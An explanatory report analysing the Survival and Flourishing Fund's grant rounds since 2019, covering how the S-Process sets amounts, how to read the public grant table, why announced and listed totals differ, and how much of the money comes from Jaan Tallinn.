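# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds since 2019: amounts, donors and recipients

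## What is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and what do its grant lists record?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects and evaluates applications for donations to organisations "concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". Many of these organisations work on the risks of advanced AI, and others on biosecurity, forecasting or longevity. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that wealthy donors provide the money and make the final decisions. The most important of these donors is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who was a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic.

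SFF publishes the grants it recommends in a single table on its website. The table covers the third quarter of 2019 to the Main Round of 2026, and its grants add up to about $214 million. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) gives a lower total of about $150 million for more than 300 projects. The grants from before 2026 add up to $151 million, so the lower figure probably describes the table before the latest round was added.

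SFF began in 2019 with a grant of roughly $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. BERI co-founder Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its evaluation method.

SFF uses the term "recommendations" because it holds a donor-advised fund (DAF) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A DAF is a charitable account in which the host charity legally owns the money and an adviser recommends where it should go. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), builds the evaluation software, runs the rounds and pays out some of the grants itself. Ethan Ashkie has led SFC since 2023.

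### How a grant gets its size

SFF calls a round's donors Funders and the people who evaluate the applications Recommenders. The 2025 round had one Funder, Tallinn, and twelve Recommenders, three of whom chose to stay anonymous.

SFF evaluates applications with the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Recommenders enter a curve for each application that interests them, showing how much good each further dollar would do. Typically the first dollars do the most good and later ones do less. The Funder enters similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Software then calculates the grants from these curves. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has taken part in SFF four times, describes a newer funding platform that uses the same method. In his account, participants take turns, each giving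 to whichever remaining opportunity ranks highest on their own curve. A grant therefore stops growing when the next dollar looks better spent elsewhere, or when the money runs out. At the end the Funder can adjust the amounts.

A large grant therefore need not reflect broad agreement. SFF designed the system to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, received a recommendation of $1,607,000 in 2025. Of this, $1,561,000 came from the "Freedom Track", a panel of three Recommenders with a special interest in preventing concentrations of authority. The six Main Track Recommenders accounted for the other $46,000.

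A full round takes six to eight months, a long wait for a small organisation, so SFF also makes faster Speculation Grants, which count toward the amount the round later recommends. The people who approve them, called Speculators, each have a budget, which grows or shrinks according to how their choices are later valued in the S-Process. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, the money comes from Tallinn, mostly through SFF's own DAF. In its rules for 2026, SFF told applicants that they needed a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration in the round, and that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. A Recommender can admit an application without one, but rarely does.

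Since 2024, the Initiative Committee has also made grants without applications and outside the S-Process. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site that reproduces SFF's descriptions of its programmes, the committee consists of Tallinn, SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters. Its grants appear in the same public table as SFF's other grants.

### Reading a row

SFF's published table has six columns: the round, the source of the money, the organisation, the amount, the receiving charity and the purpose. For example, a 2026 row for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, lists Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as the sources and the amount as "$178,000 +$493,000‡ and $3,011,000". Lightcone receives the money through its own legal body, for general support.

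The source column names two donors, and the amount column lists their contributions in the same order, separated by "and". Tallinn's part is therefore an ordinary grant of $178,000 plus $493,000 marked ‡, the symbol for a Matching Pledge, which the recipient gets only if it raises outside donations. Moskovitz's part is $3,011,000, about four fifths of the $3,682,000 total. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026), funds research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

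This reading is an inference from the notation, since the table's only footnote explains just the ‡. Rows where Tallinn is the only source have the form "$775,000 +$1,426,000‡", with no "and". In the joint rows, no ‡ ever follows the "and", so the pledges look like his alone. The amounts also don't appear to overlap, because all the figures in the 2026 rows add up to about $63.1 million, close to the $63.64 million SFF expects the round to distribute. If Moskovitz's amounts already included Tallinn's, the sum would be many millions too high.

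Some ‡ figures appear to combine a pledge with a Speculation Grant. The 2025 table gives Lightcone "$661,000 +$650,000‡", but the pledge in that year's announcement is only $500,000. The $150,000 difference equals Lightcone's Speculation Grant. Likewise, MIRI's $1,607,000‡ is the sum of a $1,392,000 pledge and a $215,000 Speculation Grant. This is probably deliberate, since the announcement has a category for Speculation Grants that remain conditional on matching. The 2026 figure of $493,000 could therefore include a Speculation Grant too.

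The other columns have quirks of their own, and some of them matter for anyone who wants to add things up.

The *Source* column reads "SFF DAF" in every 2019 row, meaning SFF's own account, which BERI had funded with a grant of Tallinn's money. Donors' names appear from 2020. In the early rounds each donor to a grant has a separate row, so LessWrong occupies three rows in the first half of 2020 ($290,000 from the DAF, $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb). Later rounds put joint donors in one row. The number of rows is therefore not a reliable count of grants.

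*Organization.* Some recipients' names change over time. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, first appears as Alpenglow Group Limited. SFF also edits existing rows. The 2025 announcement lists a $100,000 recommendation under "Open Memetics Institute", but the table now lists it under "Epistemic Garden" with the same receiving charity, which suggests that the project changed its name. The Initiative Committee's rows for 2024 include two identical $100,000 entries for Jacob Lagerros to build prototypes of security hardware for AI chips. These could be two payments or one payment entered twice, and the table doesn't show which.

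The "Receiving charity" column names the legal body that takes the money. This is often a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts donations for a project with no charitable status of its own. For example, BERI receives the money for the Oxford China Policy Lab, and Lightcone receives it for a research project called Missing Measures. Lightcone itself used to depend on a sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality. Adding up grants by receiving charity would credit sponsors with money that they pass on. Some older entries have "N/A" in this column, including $643,000 for the AI evaluation group Apollo Research in 2023, and one from 2024 has "Pledged". A ‡ also appears in the column once, in a 2024 row. It apparently marks a split between two charities rather than a Matching Pledge, since Matching Pledges did not exist until 2025.

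Nearly every entry in the *Purpose* column is "General support", for either the recipient or the project it hosts. The exceptions, such as $300,000 to the Center for AI Safety for analysis relevant to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, are mostly from the Initiative Committee. The column is therefore almost no help in sorting grants by cause, which depends on judging what each organisation mainly does.

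### Recommended, paid, pledged and distributed

There are several defensible answers to the question of how much a round gave. The 2025 announcement has the most detailed breakdown:

| SFF-2025 round | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recommended | $34.33 million |
| – already paid as Speculation Grants | $6.15 million |
| – conditional on matching donations | $9.71 million |
| – unconditional, still to be paid | $18.47 million |
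| Speculation Grants in excess of recommendations | $0.59 million |
| Expected total distribution | $34.92 million |

When a recipient's Speculation Grant is smaller than its eventual recommendation, SFF deducts the grant from the recommendation, but the public table shows the full recommendation, so adding Speculation Grants to the table's amounts would count the same money twice. When the Speculation Grant is larger, the recipient keeps the larger sum, but the table still shows the smaller recommendation. For example, the table lists $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which had already received a Speculation Grant of $520,000. In 2025, seven recipients had Speculation Grants larger than their recommendations, and the differences add up to $589,911, which accounts for all of the $0.59 million.

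If those seven account for everything, the announced total and the table both seem to exclude Speculation Grants to applicants who received no funding recommendation in the round. There were probably some, since nearly every evaluated application had a Speculation Grant. SFF has published at least some Speculation Grants separately, in its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*.

Each round has two totals, which can differ for the reasons above. The *announced total* is the amount SFF states for the round, and the *listed total* is the sum of the round's rows. Neither is a record of payments. The announced total for 2025, for example, counts every Matching Pledge in full, although recipients could still fail to raise the outside money. SFF's wording has become more careful. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes the totals up to the first half of 2023 as "distributed" and those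 from the second half of that year onward as "expected to be distributed".

### What is missing from the list

The table lists only successful applications and omits the amounts requested, so readers can't calculate how selective a round was or tell whether a small grant reflects a modest request or a lukewarm evaluation. For example, either could explain why the Center for Applied Rationality received a recommendation of $5,000 in 2026, after $1,207,000 in the first half of 2021.

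The table also doesn't show whether each recommendation was completed, and SFF warns that Tallinn may not finalise one if the logistics prove too difficult. It gives no payment dates and doesn't distinguish grants from investments, although SFF's rules for 2026 allow either for companies. The $667,000 listed for the company Ovelle Bio in 2025, for example, could be a gift or a stake in the company.

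The table omits details given in a round's announcement, including asterisks and the breakdown by track. In the announcement, Ovelle Bio's recommendation has two asterisks, which means that at least two Recommenders wished to disown it publicly.

The table also doesn't mark ties between recipients and organisers, so only readers who know the people involved will notice them. For the first half of 2021, it lists $898,000 for Critch's own work at Berkeley. BERI, where he volunteers as president, appears repeatedly as both a recipient and a sponsor.

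Finally, the table does not cover all of Tallinn's philanthropy. Funders can make grants that the S-Process did not endorse. SFF also publishes recommendations beyond the available funding for other donors to consider, as in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), but these are not grants and do not appear in the table. SFF cautions above the table that recent decisions may be missing too. The only Initiative Committee rows are from 2024, so the committee may have made no grants since, or SFF may not have added them yet. Three smaller 2026 rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, also have no rows; SFF planned to announce their results by the end of November.

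## How much money did each round allocate?

SFF's first listed round, in the third quarter of 2019, recommended $880,000 to six organisations. The 2026 Main Round has 115 rows totalling $63.1 million. Growth between the two was uneven, and the pattern depends on whether one counts by round or by year and on which of SFF's totals one uses.

Amounts in the table below are in millions of dollars. Most of the estimates and announced totals come from SFF's archive of announcements. The listed totals are sums of the rows in SFF's public table as it stood on 16 November 2026. H1 and H2 are the first and second halves of a year. SFF gave each donor a separate row in 2020 and 2021, so for those years the last column counts all of a recipient's rows in a round as one grant.

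| Round | SFF's estimate | Announced total | Listed total | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | – | – | 0.88 | 6 |
| 2019-Q4 | 1–2 | 2.01 | 0.92 | 14 |
| 2020-H1 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2020-H2 | 2.5–3 | 3.63 | 3.61 | 21 |
| 2021-H1 | 9–10 | 9.76 | 9.76 | 27 |
| 2021-H2 | 8–12 | 9.61 | 9.61 | 17 |
| 2022-H1 | 5–10 | 8.06 | 8.72 | 32 |
| 2022-H2 | 8 | 10 | 9.50 | 28 |
| 2023-H1 | 10 | 21 | 20.08 | 29 |
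| 2023-H2 | 9–21 | 21.29 | 11.16 | 47 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 | 19.86 | 80 |
| 2024, AI chip hardware | 1–4 | 4.1 | 4.10 | 9 |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | – | – | 16.61 | 28 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 (34.33 recommended) | 34.33 | 88 |
| 2026 Main Round | 14–28 | 63.64 | 63.14 | 115 |

The Initiative Committee has no announced total, so its row rests on the public table alone.

### Why the totals differ

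The announced and listed totals agree, apart from rounding, in five rounds: the first half of 2020, both halves of 2021 and the two rounds of 2024. In the other rounds, the totals differ by between $20,000 (second half of 2020) and $10.1 million (second half of 2023).

Several of the gaps arise because SFF's table does not consistently count the excess when a Speculation Grant was larger than the eventual recommendation. The 2024 rows include this excess, so the two totals for that year match, but the 2025 rows omit it, which produces that year's gap of $0.59 million.

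The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute is an example of the trouble this can cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $53,000 and an earlier Speculation Grant of $260,000 for the institute, and the public table shows $260,000. In 2025 its recommendation was $85,000 and its Speculation Grant was $235,000, but the table shows $85,000. A reader of the table would think the institute's funding had fallen by two thirds, when it had fallen by about a tenth.

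The 2024 round recommended $19.01 million, but SFF expected to distribute $19.86 million. The entire difference comes from seven recipients whose Speculation Grants exceeded their recommendations by a total of $847,000. A laboratory at the Australian National University accounts for more than half of that excess, with a recommendation of $32,000 and a Speculation Grant of $480,000.

The 2026 gap of about $0.5 million is close to the 2025 gap and probably has the same cause. SFF describes both totals as funding "expected to be distributed".

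The older gaps are harder to explain. For the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, SFF gives figures only in whole millions, $10 million and $21 million, while the listed totals are $9.5 million and $20.1 million. Rounding alone doesn't quite explain either difference. Excess Speculation Grants could explain the rest, but this is a guess based on how SFF counted later.

In the first half of 2022 the mismatch is reversed, and the rows total $660,000 more than SFF announced. Six of the rows look like later additions, which SFF often warns readers to expect in its announcements. They come after 26 rows sorted from the largest grant ($1,274,000) to the smallest ($15,000), but are in no particular order themselves, starting with $80,000 for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. These six total only $183,000, so $477,000 remains unexplained.

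The total for the fourth quarter of 2019 is the most puzzling. SFF announced $2.01 million, more than twice the $920,000 in the rows. The announcement may have covered both 2019 rounds, whose rows add up to $1.8 million. Or it may have included money that donors gave directly, which would be missing from the rows because every 2019 row names SFF's own account as the source. SFF also described only "most" of its decisions as final at the time. The sums are small by later standards, but the discrepancy makes the first year's total uncertain by roughly half.

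### Lightspeed Grants

Almost all of the remaining discrepancy comes from the second half of 2023, when SFF announced $21.29 million but listed $11.16 million. The main reason is Lightspeed Grants, a separate grant programme that ran at the same time with its own Recommenders.

Tallinn was the largest Funder of both programmes, and many of the same organisations applied to both. To avoid giving an applicant too much, Lightspeed set its amounts first and SFF's participants took them into account when setting theirs (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). SFF included the Lightspeed grants in its announcement of the results at Tallinn's request, and put them in a column next to its own so that readers could see each recipient's combined total.

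The two programmes funded rather different things. Lightspeed's column has 95 entries, many for individuals or very small projects, such as $2,200 for a podcast on AI risk and $10,600 for one person to learn alignment research. The largest is $493,000 for Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group.

The announced total has three parts:

- $9.16 million that SFF's own S-Process recommended
- $9.62 million that Lightspeed recommended
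- $2.51 million that recipients had already received beyond what the two processes recommended, from Speculation Grants and from one grant that Tallinn made on his own

The public table contains all of the first part but only about $2 million of the second. Lightspeed paid its grants in two tranches, and SFF's rows include the second tranche for 23 recipients. For example, Apollo Research's row of $643,000 includes $490,000 from Tallinn through SFF, $115,331 through SFC, and a second Lightspeed tranche of $37,669, but not the first tranche of $239,500. About 70 of the 95 Lightspeed recipients have no row for this round. For most of them, the announcement left the details to a future announcement from Lightspeed.

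The table therefore omits about $7.6 million of Lightspeed money and the $2.51 million of earlier funding, which together make up the $10.1 million gap.

As a result, some rows greatly understate a group's funding. The table lists $223,000 for the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already awarded the group $1 million. It lists $345,000 for the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers and had a Speculation Grant of $885,000. It lists $55,000 for Orthogonal. According to the notes in SFF's announcement, Orthogonal should have received a $275,000 Speculation Grant and a first Lightspeed tranche of $438,000, a total of $713,000.

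Lightspeed belongs in a history of SFF's giving if the subject is Tallinn's philanthropy, but not if it is the output of the S-Process. Excluding Lightspeed, SFF's recommendations fell by more than half from the first half of 2023 to the second.

### Years instead of rounds

SFF held two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, and since 2024 it has held one main round a year. Comparing a half-year round with an annual one exaggerates the growth. From the first half of 2023 to 2025, for example, the announced total of a round rose by two thirds, from $21 million to $34.9 million. Grouped by year, the same figures show a decline:

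| Year | Announced ($ million) | Listed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 18.1 | 18.2 |
| 2023 | 42.3 | 31.2 |
| 2024 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| 2025 | 34.9 | 34.3 |
| 2026 (Main Round only) | 63.6 | 63.1 |

The 2024 total of $40.6 million includes $16.6 million from the Initiative Committee. Only the listed amount is available for that money, so both columns use it. The main round and the hardware round together come to $24 million, well below 2025. One committee grant, $4 million to the Canadian AI institute Mila, is about as large as the entire hardware round.

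Announced totals more than doubled in 2023, slipped in 2024 and 2025, and jumped again in 2026. Before 2026, listed totals were highest in 2024. The same is true of announced totals if Lightspeed is excluded, which lowers the 2023 figure to $32.7 million.

The apparent fall in 2025 may not be real, because the table could be missing Initiative Committee grants from that year. About $5.7 million in missing grants, a third of what the committee gave in 2024, would raise the 2025 total to the 2024 level.

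Amounts are also listed under the year of the round rather than the year of payment. Speculation Grants can be paid earlier, and Matching Pledges can be paid later or never. Based on the rows marked ‡, about $9 million of the 2026 total, or 14%, is conditional on matching, compared with 28% in 2025. The amount not conditional on matching therefore grew faster than the total, from $24.6 million to about $54 million.

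The announced column totals about $226 million, while the rows total $214 million. Nearly all of the $12 million difference comes from the second half of 2023.

### Estimates and outcomes

SFF publishes an estimated range before each round, and the totals have usually exceeded it. Of the 13 rounds with an estimate, ten went over the top of the range, by as little as $10,000 in the fourth quarter of 2019. The other three, all in 2021 and the first half of 2022, finished within the range.

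Some of the nine rounds came close to their estimates. The hardware round exceeded its range by $0.1 million, and the round in the second half of 2023 exceeded its range only because SFF counted Lightspeed's grants. But the round in the first half of 2023 distributed $21 million against an estimate of $10 million. Recommendations in the 2025 round totaled $34.3 million against a maximum of $20 million, and the 2026 Main Round reached $63.6 million against a maximum of $28 million. The 2026 Main Round alone also exceeded the $20–40 million that SFF had expected to distribute across all of that year's rounds, including the three smaller ones.

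SFF reports that these results exceeded its estimates but doesn't say why. Its notice of the 2026 result, for example, gives the total and the estimate without explaining the difference. The announcements do contain some clues to the reasons.

A round can grow beyond its estimate, which is not a budget, if evaluators find more to like than they expected and the Funder agrees. In the second half of 2023, according to SFF, the Recommenders and Funders themselves determined the total that the round would aim for.

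The 2025 breakdown shows where this happened. SFF had estimated $6–12 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million each for the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, the second of the two specialised panels. The results were:

- Main Track: $14.97 million
- Freedom Track: $13.99 million
- Fairness Track: $1.8 million
- Synthetic Mean Recommender: $3.58 million

The last of these is a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. The three track estimates already add up to the overall $10–20 million, so the simulated evaluator's recommendations seem to have been in addition to that amount.

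The Freedom Track's total was three and a half times the most that SFF had expected. This was due more to the panel's generosity than to an abundance of good proposals about freedom. Recommenders recommended grants across tracks so often that SFF thought the tracks had become less meaningful, and applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the evaluators combined. A year earlier, the track's recommendations totaled $3.29 million, slightly above its range of $1–3 million.

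Matching Pledges may also have raised the 2025 total. Applicants who accepted one received a boost in the S-Process because the software gave them credit for the outside money the pledge would attract. Even without the pledges, the remaining $24.6 million would have exceeded the estimate.

Another possible reason is that there was more to fund. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Mowshowitz recalls struggling to find worthy applications as a Recommender in 2021. By 2024 he saw "an abundance of worthy causes", and in 2025 still more, many of them growing beyond what the round could support. This is one evaluator's impression, in a post that encourages readers to donate, but it fits with SFF publishing lists of further opportunities for other donors after both the 2024 and 2025 rounds. A greater supply of worthy causes can't explain the first half of 2023, when the total doubled but the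 number of grants hardly changed.

The 2026 result is easier to explain because Moskovitz joined that round, contributing about $29 million if the joint rows are read as described earlier. Even without him, though, Tallinn's remaining $34 million would have exceeded the estimate's $28 million maximum. That estimate was also similar to the one for 2025. SFF raised the Main Track range from $6–12 million to $10–20 million but kept the range for a specialised track at $2–4 million, even though the Freedom Track had just recommended $14 million. Apparently SFF either did not expect the 2025 overshoot to recur or preferred to promise applicants too little rather than too much.

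### The number and size of grants

SFF's rounds have grown sometimes because it made more grants and sometimes because it made larger ones. The next table compares an early round with a middle one and the four largest since, using the listed amounts and counting Matching Pledges in full.

| Round | Grants | Median grant | Share of the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | 14 | $50,000 | 63% |
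| 2022-H2 | 28 | $198,000 | 52% |
| 2023-H1 | 29 | $380,000 | 48% |
| 2024 | 80 | $165,000 | 26% |
| 2025 | 88 | $241,000 | 24% |
| 2026 Main Round | 115 | $329,000 | 22% |

The total doubled in the first half of 2023 because grants were larger. SFF made 29 grants, only one more than in the previous round, but the median nearly doubled. The largest grant, $3,247,000 or a sixth of the round's total, went to the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation.

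The main round of 2024 distributed almost the same amount as that round, about $20 million, but divided it into 80 grants, and the median grant fell by more than half. SFF had doubled the number of Recommenders since the second half of 2023, from six to twelve, and introduced the specialised tracks. More evaluators with more varied tastes would tend to spread the money more widely, because the system favours whatever any one of them is excited about. The move from two rounds a year to one also matters, because a single round now had to serve all of the year's applicants. The two 2023 rounds together made 76 grants, only four fewer than the main round of 2024.

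Since then both numbers have risen. From 2025 to 2026, the listed total grew by 84%, the number of grants by 31% and the average grant by 41%. The median grant in 2026 was still below that of the first half of 2023.

SFF's money has become somewhat more unequally distributed, measured by the share that goes to the larger half of each round's grants. That share was 75% in the fourth quarter of 2019, 84% in the second half of 2022 and 87% in 2026. The share of the five largest grants has fallen steadily, from 63% to 22%, but mostly because the number of grants has grown. Five grants were more than a third of all those made in the fourth quarter of 2019, but only about 4% of those in 2026.

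The share of funding going to any single recipient has declined. The Alignment Research Center received 23% of the round in the second half of 2022. The largest grant of 2026, to Lightcone Infrastructure, was bigger in dollars than that grant but made up less than 6% of the total.

In the 2026 round, eighteen grants of $1 million or more made up half of the money. Another eighteen grants were for less than $50,000 each and totaled $432,000, less than 1% of the round.

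## How much of the money is Jaan Tallinn's, and how has his giving grown?

About 84% of the $214 million in SFF's table comes from Jaan Tallinn. The table lists $177.5 million under his name and another $2.9 million from SFF's own donor-advised fund, which began with his money. Before 2026 he accounted for 97% of the total. His share fell to 54% in the 2026 Main Round because Dustin Moskovitz contributed about $29 million, while Tallinn gave roughly the same amount as the year before.

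### Where his fortune comes from

Before Skype, Tallinn was a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa, according to *Jaan TALLINN* (SCAI, 2023), a biography on a Singapore government website. He invested his Skype money in start-ups, including DeepMind and later Anthropic. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), a Fortune profile, reported an estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019.

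By 2020 most of that wealth was in bitcoin and ether, according to Coinspeaker's *Skype Co-founder Donates Bitcoin and Ethereum to UK AI Firm* (2020), which relays Fortune's reporting. He also donated some of the cryptocurrency directly, including 50 bitcoins and 350 ether to the London company Faculty AI.

The $900 million estimate is a poor guide to his current wealth because it predates the founding of Anthropic, and cryptocurrency prices have changed a lot since the estimate was made.

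### His contributions by year

The amounts below are in millions of dollars and count Matching Pledges in full. Tallinn's share in the last column includes money from SFF's own account.

| Year | Under Tallinn's name | From SFF's account | All listed grants | Tallinn's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 1.8 | 1.8 | 100% |
| 2020 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 87% |
| 2021 | 18.4 | – | 19.4 | 95% |
| 2022 | 18.2 | – | 18.2 | 100% |
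| 2023 | 29.7 | – | 31.2 | 95% |
| 2024 | 39.2 | – | 40.6 | 97% |
| 2025 | 34.3 | – | 34.3 | 100% |
| 2026 (Main Round only) | 34.1 | – | 63.1 | 54% |

The money from SFF's account came indirectly from Tallinn, since he funded BERI's founding grant. The rows with this source add up to $2.88 million, but SFF puts BERI's grant at "approximately $2 million". Tallinn most likely paid in more later, since SFF says only that BERI's grant funded it "initially", and the same account has since handled most of his Speculation Grants. Investment growth could also explain part of the difference. The stated figure might instead leave out the money for the first round, which was $880,000, almost exactly the difference, but this could be a coincidence. The unexplained amount is only 0.4% of everything SFF has listed.

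One further row from 2020, for a $218,000 grant to a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gives the source as "SAF". This could be a misprint for SFF's own account or the name of another account, since SFF sometimes uses other donor-advised funds. The table above doesn't count this grant as Tallinn's.

The 2023 figure is probably too high. SFF's list names Tallinn as the only source of every grant from the first half of that year, but a commenter on *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (2023) pointed out that the round had two Funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and that the list didn't divide the grants between them. For the largest grant, to the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, SFF lists $3,247,000 from Tallinn, but a reader's summary of Tallinn's donation records, posted under his 2023 overview of his giving,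 lists only $1,846,000. The other $1.4 million may well have come from FLI. Both sources list $1,733,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure.

Tallinn's giving peaked in 2024 only because the Initiative Committee gave $16.6 million of his money outside the S-Process. He contributed $22.6 million through the S-Process that year, less than in 2023 even after subtracting the doubtful $1.4 million and the roughly $2 million of Lightspeed Grants money from the 2023 figure. His S-Process giving then rose by half in 2025 and stayed level in 2026.

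Excluding Matching Pledges doesn't change that last comparison much. In SFF's table, they make up $9.4 million of Tallinn's 2025 total (the announcement put them at $9.7 million) and $9.0 million of his 2026 total. The remaining amount, which doesn't depend on outside donations, is about $25 million in each year. Almost all the growth in the 2026 Main Round therefore came from Moskovitz.

But 2026 isn't finished. Tallinn is also the Funder of the three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that each would distribute $2–4 million. If they do, his total for the year will be $40–46 million, slightly above the 2024 peak.

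### A pledge measured in ether

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn committed to giving a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024. The minimum was the value of 20,000 ether at its lowest price that year.

If the donor's wealth is largely in ether, a pledge of this kind rises and falls with it. Using the lowest price also keeps a brief peak from increasing what the donor has to give. The disadvantage for recipients is that nobody knows the final minimum until the year is over.

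Tallinn published an overview of his giving after each year. He counts "endpoint grants", which are roughly grants to organisations that will use the money themselves rather than pass it on. The next table compares his figures for three of the years with the amounts under his name in SFF's table. All figures are in millions of dollars except the price of ether.

| Year | Lowest price of ether | Pledged minimum | Endpoint grants | Listed by SFF |
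|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | 14.4 | 22 | 18.4 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | 23.8 | 44 | 29.7 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | 42 | 51 | 39.2 |

Tallinn exceeded the minimum he had promised in all three years, by about 50% in 2021, 85% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The minimum almost tripled over the period and his giving more than doubled, so the price of ether probably explains some of the growth in SFF's rounds. It can't explain all of the growth, because in 2023 he gave $20 million more than the minimum.

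In 2022, Tallinn mentioned in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* a "substantial charitable project" that his figures did not yet include. He expected to report it later if ether held its price, because the S-Process alone could not handle the amounts he would then have to give.

This may help explain why the Initiative Committee appeared in 2024. By his own count, Tallinn gave $51 million that year. Without the committee's $16.6 million, he would have given about $34 million, well short of the $42 million minimum, unless he had given the money another way. He might have made many of the same grants privately, and SFF has not given this as the reason.

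The pledge ended with 2024. In April 2025, Tallinn wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his philanthropy would continue, but he did not set a new multi-year minimum. He reported making more than $4 million in grants in the first three months of 2025 and pledging at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. That round eventually recommended $34.3 million of his money, more than three times the $10 million.

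A reader asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for giving away the rest, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. Tallinn replied that he did not. He wrote that his timelines were uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.

### How much of his giving goes through SFF

In the three years above, SFF's table lists $87 million under Tallinn's name, while he reported $117 million in endpoint grants. This suggests that about three quarters of his giving appears in the table.

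The estimate is rough because the two sources don't assign grants to years in the same way. For 2021, for example, SFF listed $2.8 million from Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, two funds that make grants of their own. Tallinn counted only $1.9 million that year for all the regranting organisations he supported, including these two, so he probably counted part of SFF's 2021 figure in 2022. He also included regranting in his total, though he conceded that some of it perhaps should not be there.

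The gap between Tallinn's figures and SFF's is largest for 2023. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* reports $44 million, or $43.2 million after software development and administrative costs, while SFF lists $29.7 million. Lightspeed Grants accounts for some of the difference, since most of its money is missing from SFF's table. Tallinn also made large grants that neither programme lists. The biggest entry in the reader's summary of his 2023 donations, $2.8 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is not in SFF's table.

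SFF's list is therefore a good record of what Tallinn's delegates recommended, but it doesn't include everything he funded. His own donation records are also worth checking to see whether he supports a particular organisation.

### The Initiative Committee

The Initiative Committee takes no applications, and SFF advised anyone with a proposal to use the S-Process and Speculation Grants instead. The committee's money goes through SFC.

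Tallinn sits on it with SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters. SFF doesn't explain in its announcement how they vote, how many votes a grant needs or whether Tallinn has a veto. Since the money is his, he could presumably refuse to pay even without one.

The committee appears to have set its grant amounts by discussion rather than calculation. Of its 28 listed grants, 25 are exact multiples of $100,000. Only one of the 80 grants in that year's main S-Process round is such a multiple, as one would expect when software derives the amounts from evaluators' curves. The committee's grants were also larger, with a median of $400,000, compared with $165,000 in the main round.

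The largest by far was the $4 million for Mila, the Montreal institute founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. This was for a project called Safe AI for Humanity and accounts for 24% of the committee's spending. After it come:

- Lightcone Infrastructure, $1.72 million for general support
- the Center for AI Safety, $1 million
- the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, $1 million
- the Signal Foundation, which supports the messaging app Signal, $1 million

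The committee sometimes added a lot to what the S-Process had recommended. In the 2024 main round, the S-Process recommended $513,500 for Lightcone, and the committee gave it nearly four times as much, including $200,000 for hardware prototypes. The AI Policy Institute, a policy-polling group, received $142,000 from the main round and $300,000 from the committee. The main round's amounts are therefore not necessarily Tallinn's final judgment of how much an organisation should have.

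Some recipients were close to the people giving the money. Tallinn is on the board of the Center for AI Safety, which together with its Action Fund received $2.3 million from the committee. Mowshowitz, whose writing about SFF is one of the main outside accounts of how it works, received $200,000 as an "unconditional gift" and was a Recommender in the Freedom Track the following year. A donor is free to support organisations he helps run, and SFF names the recipients openly. But these grants aren't evidence of independent evaluation in the way an S-Process recommendation might be, and the table doesn't show whether Tallinn took part in the votes on the Center for AI Safety.

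SFF lists no committee grants after 2024, but its website still describes in the present tense how it processes them, so the committee may still be active unless that sentence is out of date. The $4 million that Tallinn gave in early 2025 isn't clear evidence either way, because some or all of it could have been Speculation Grants, which SFF later counted toward the 2025 round.

### What he wants the money to do

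SFF refers applicants to Tallinn's philanthropic priorities, which it says play a guiding role. But Recommenders may support applications outside those priorities, and sometimes do, while the Speculators weigh the priorities against SFF's mission and their own reasoning. A grant under Tallinn's name can therefore be one he would not have chosen himself, such as the $20,000 for the Cave Exploration Society in 2022.

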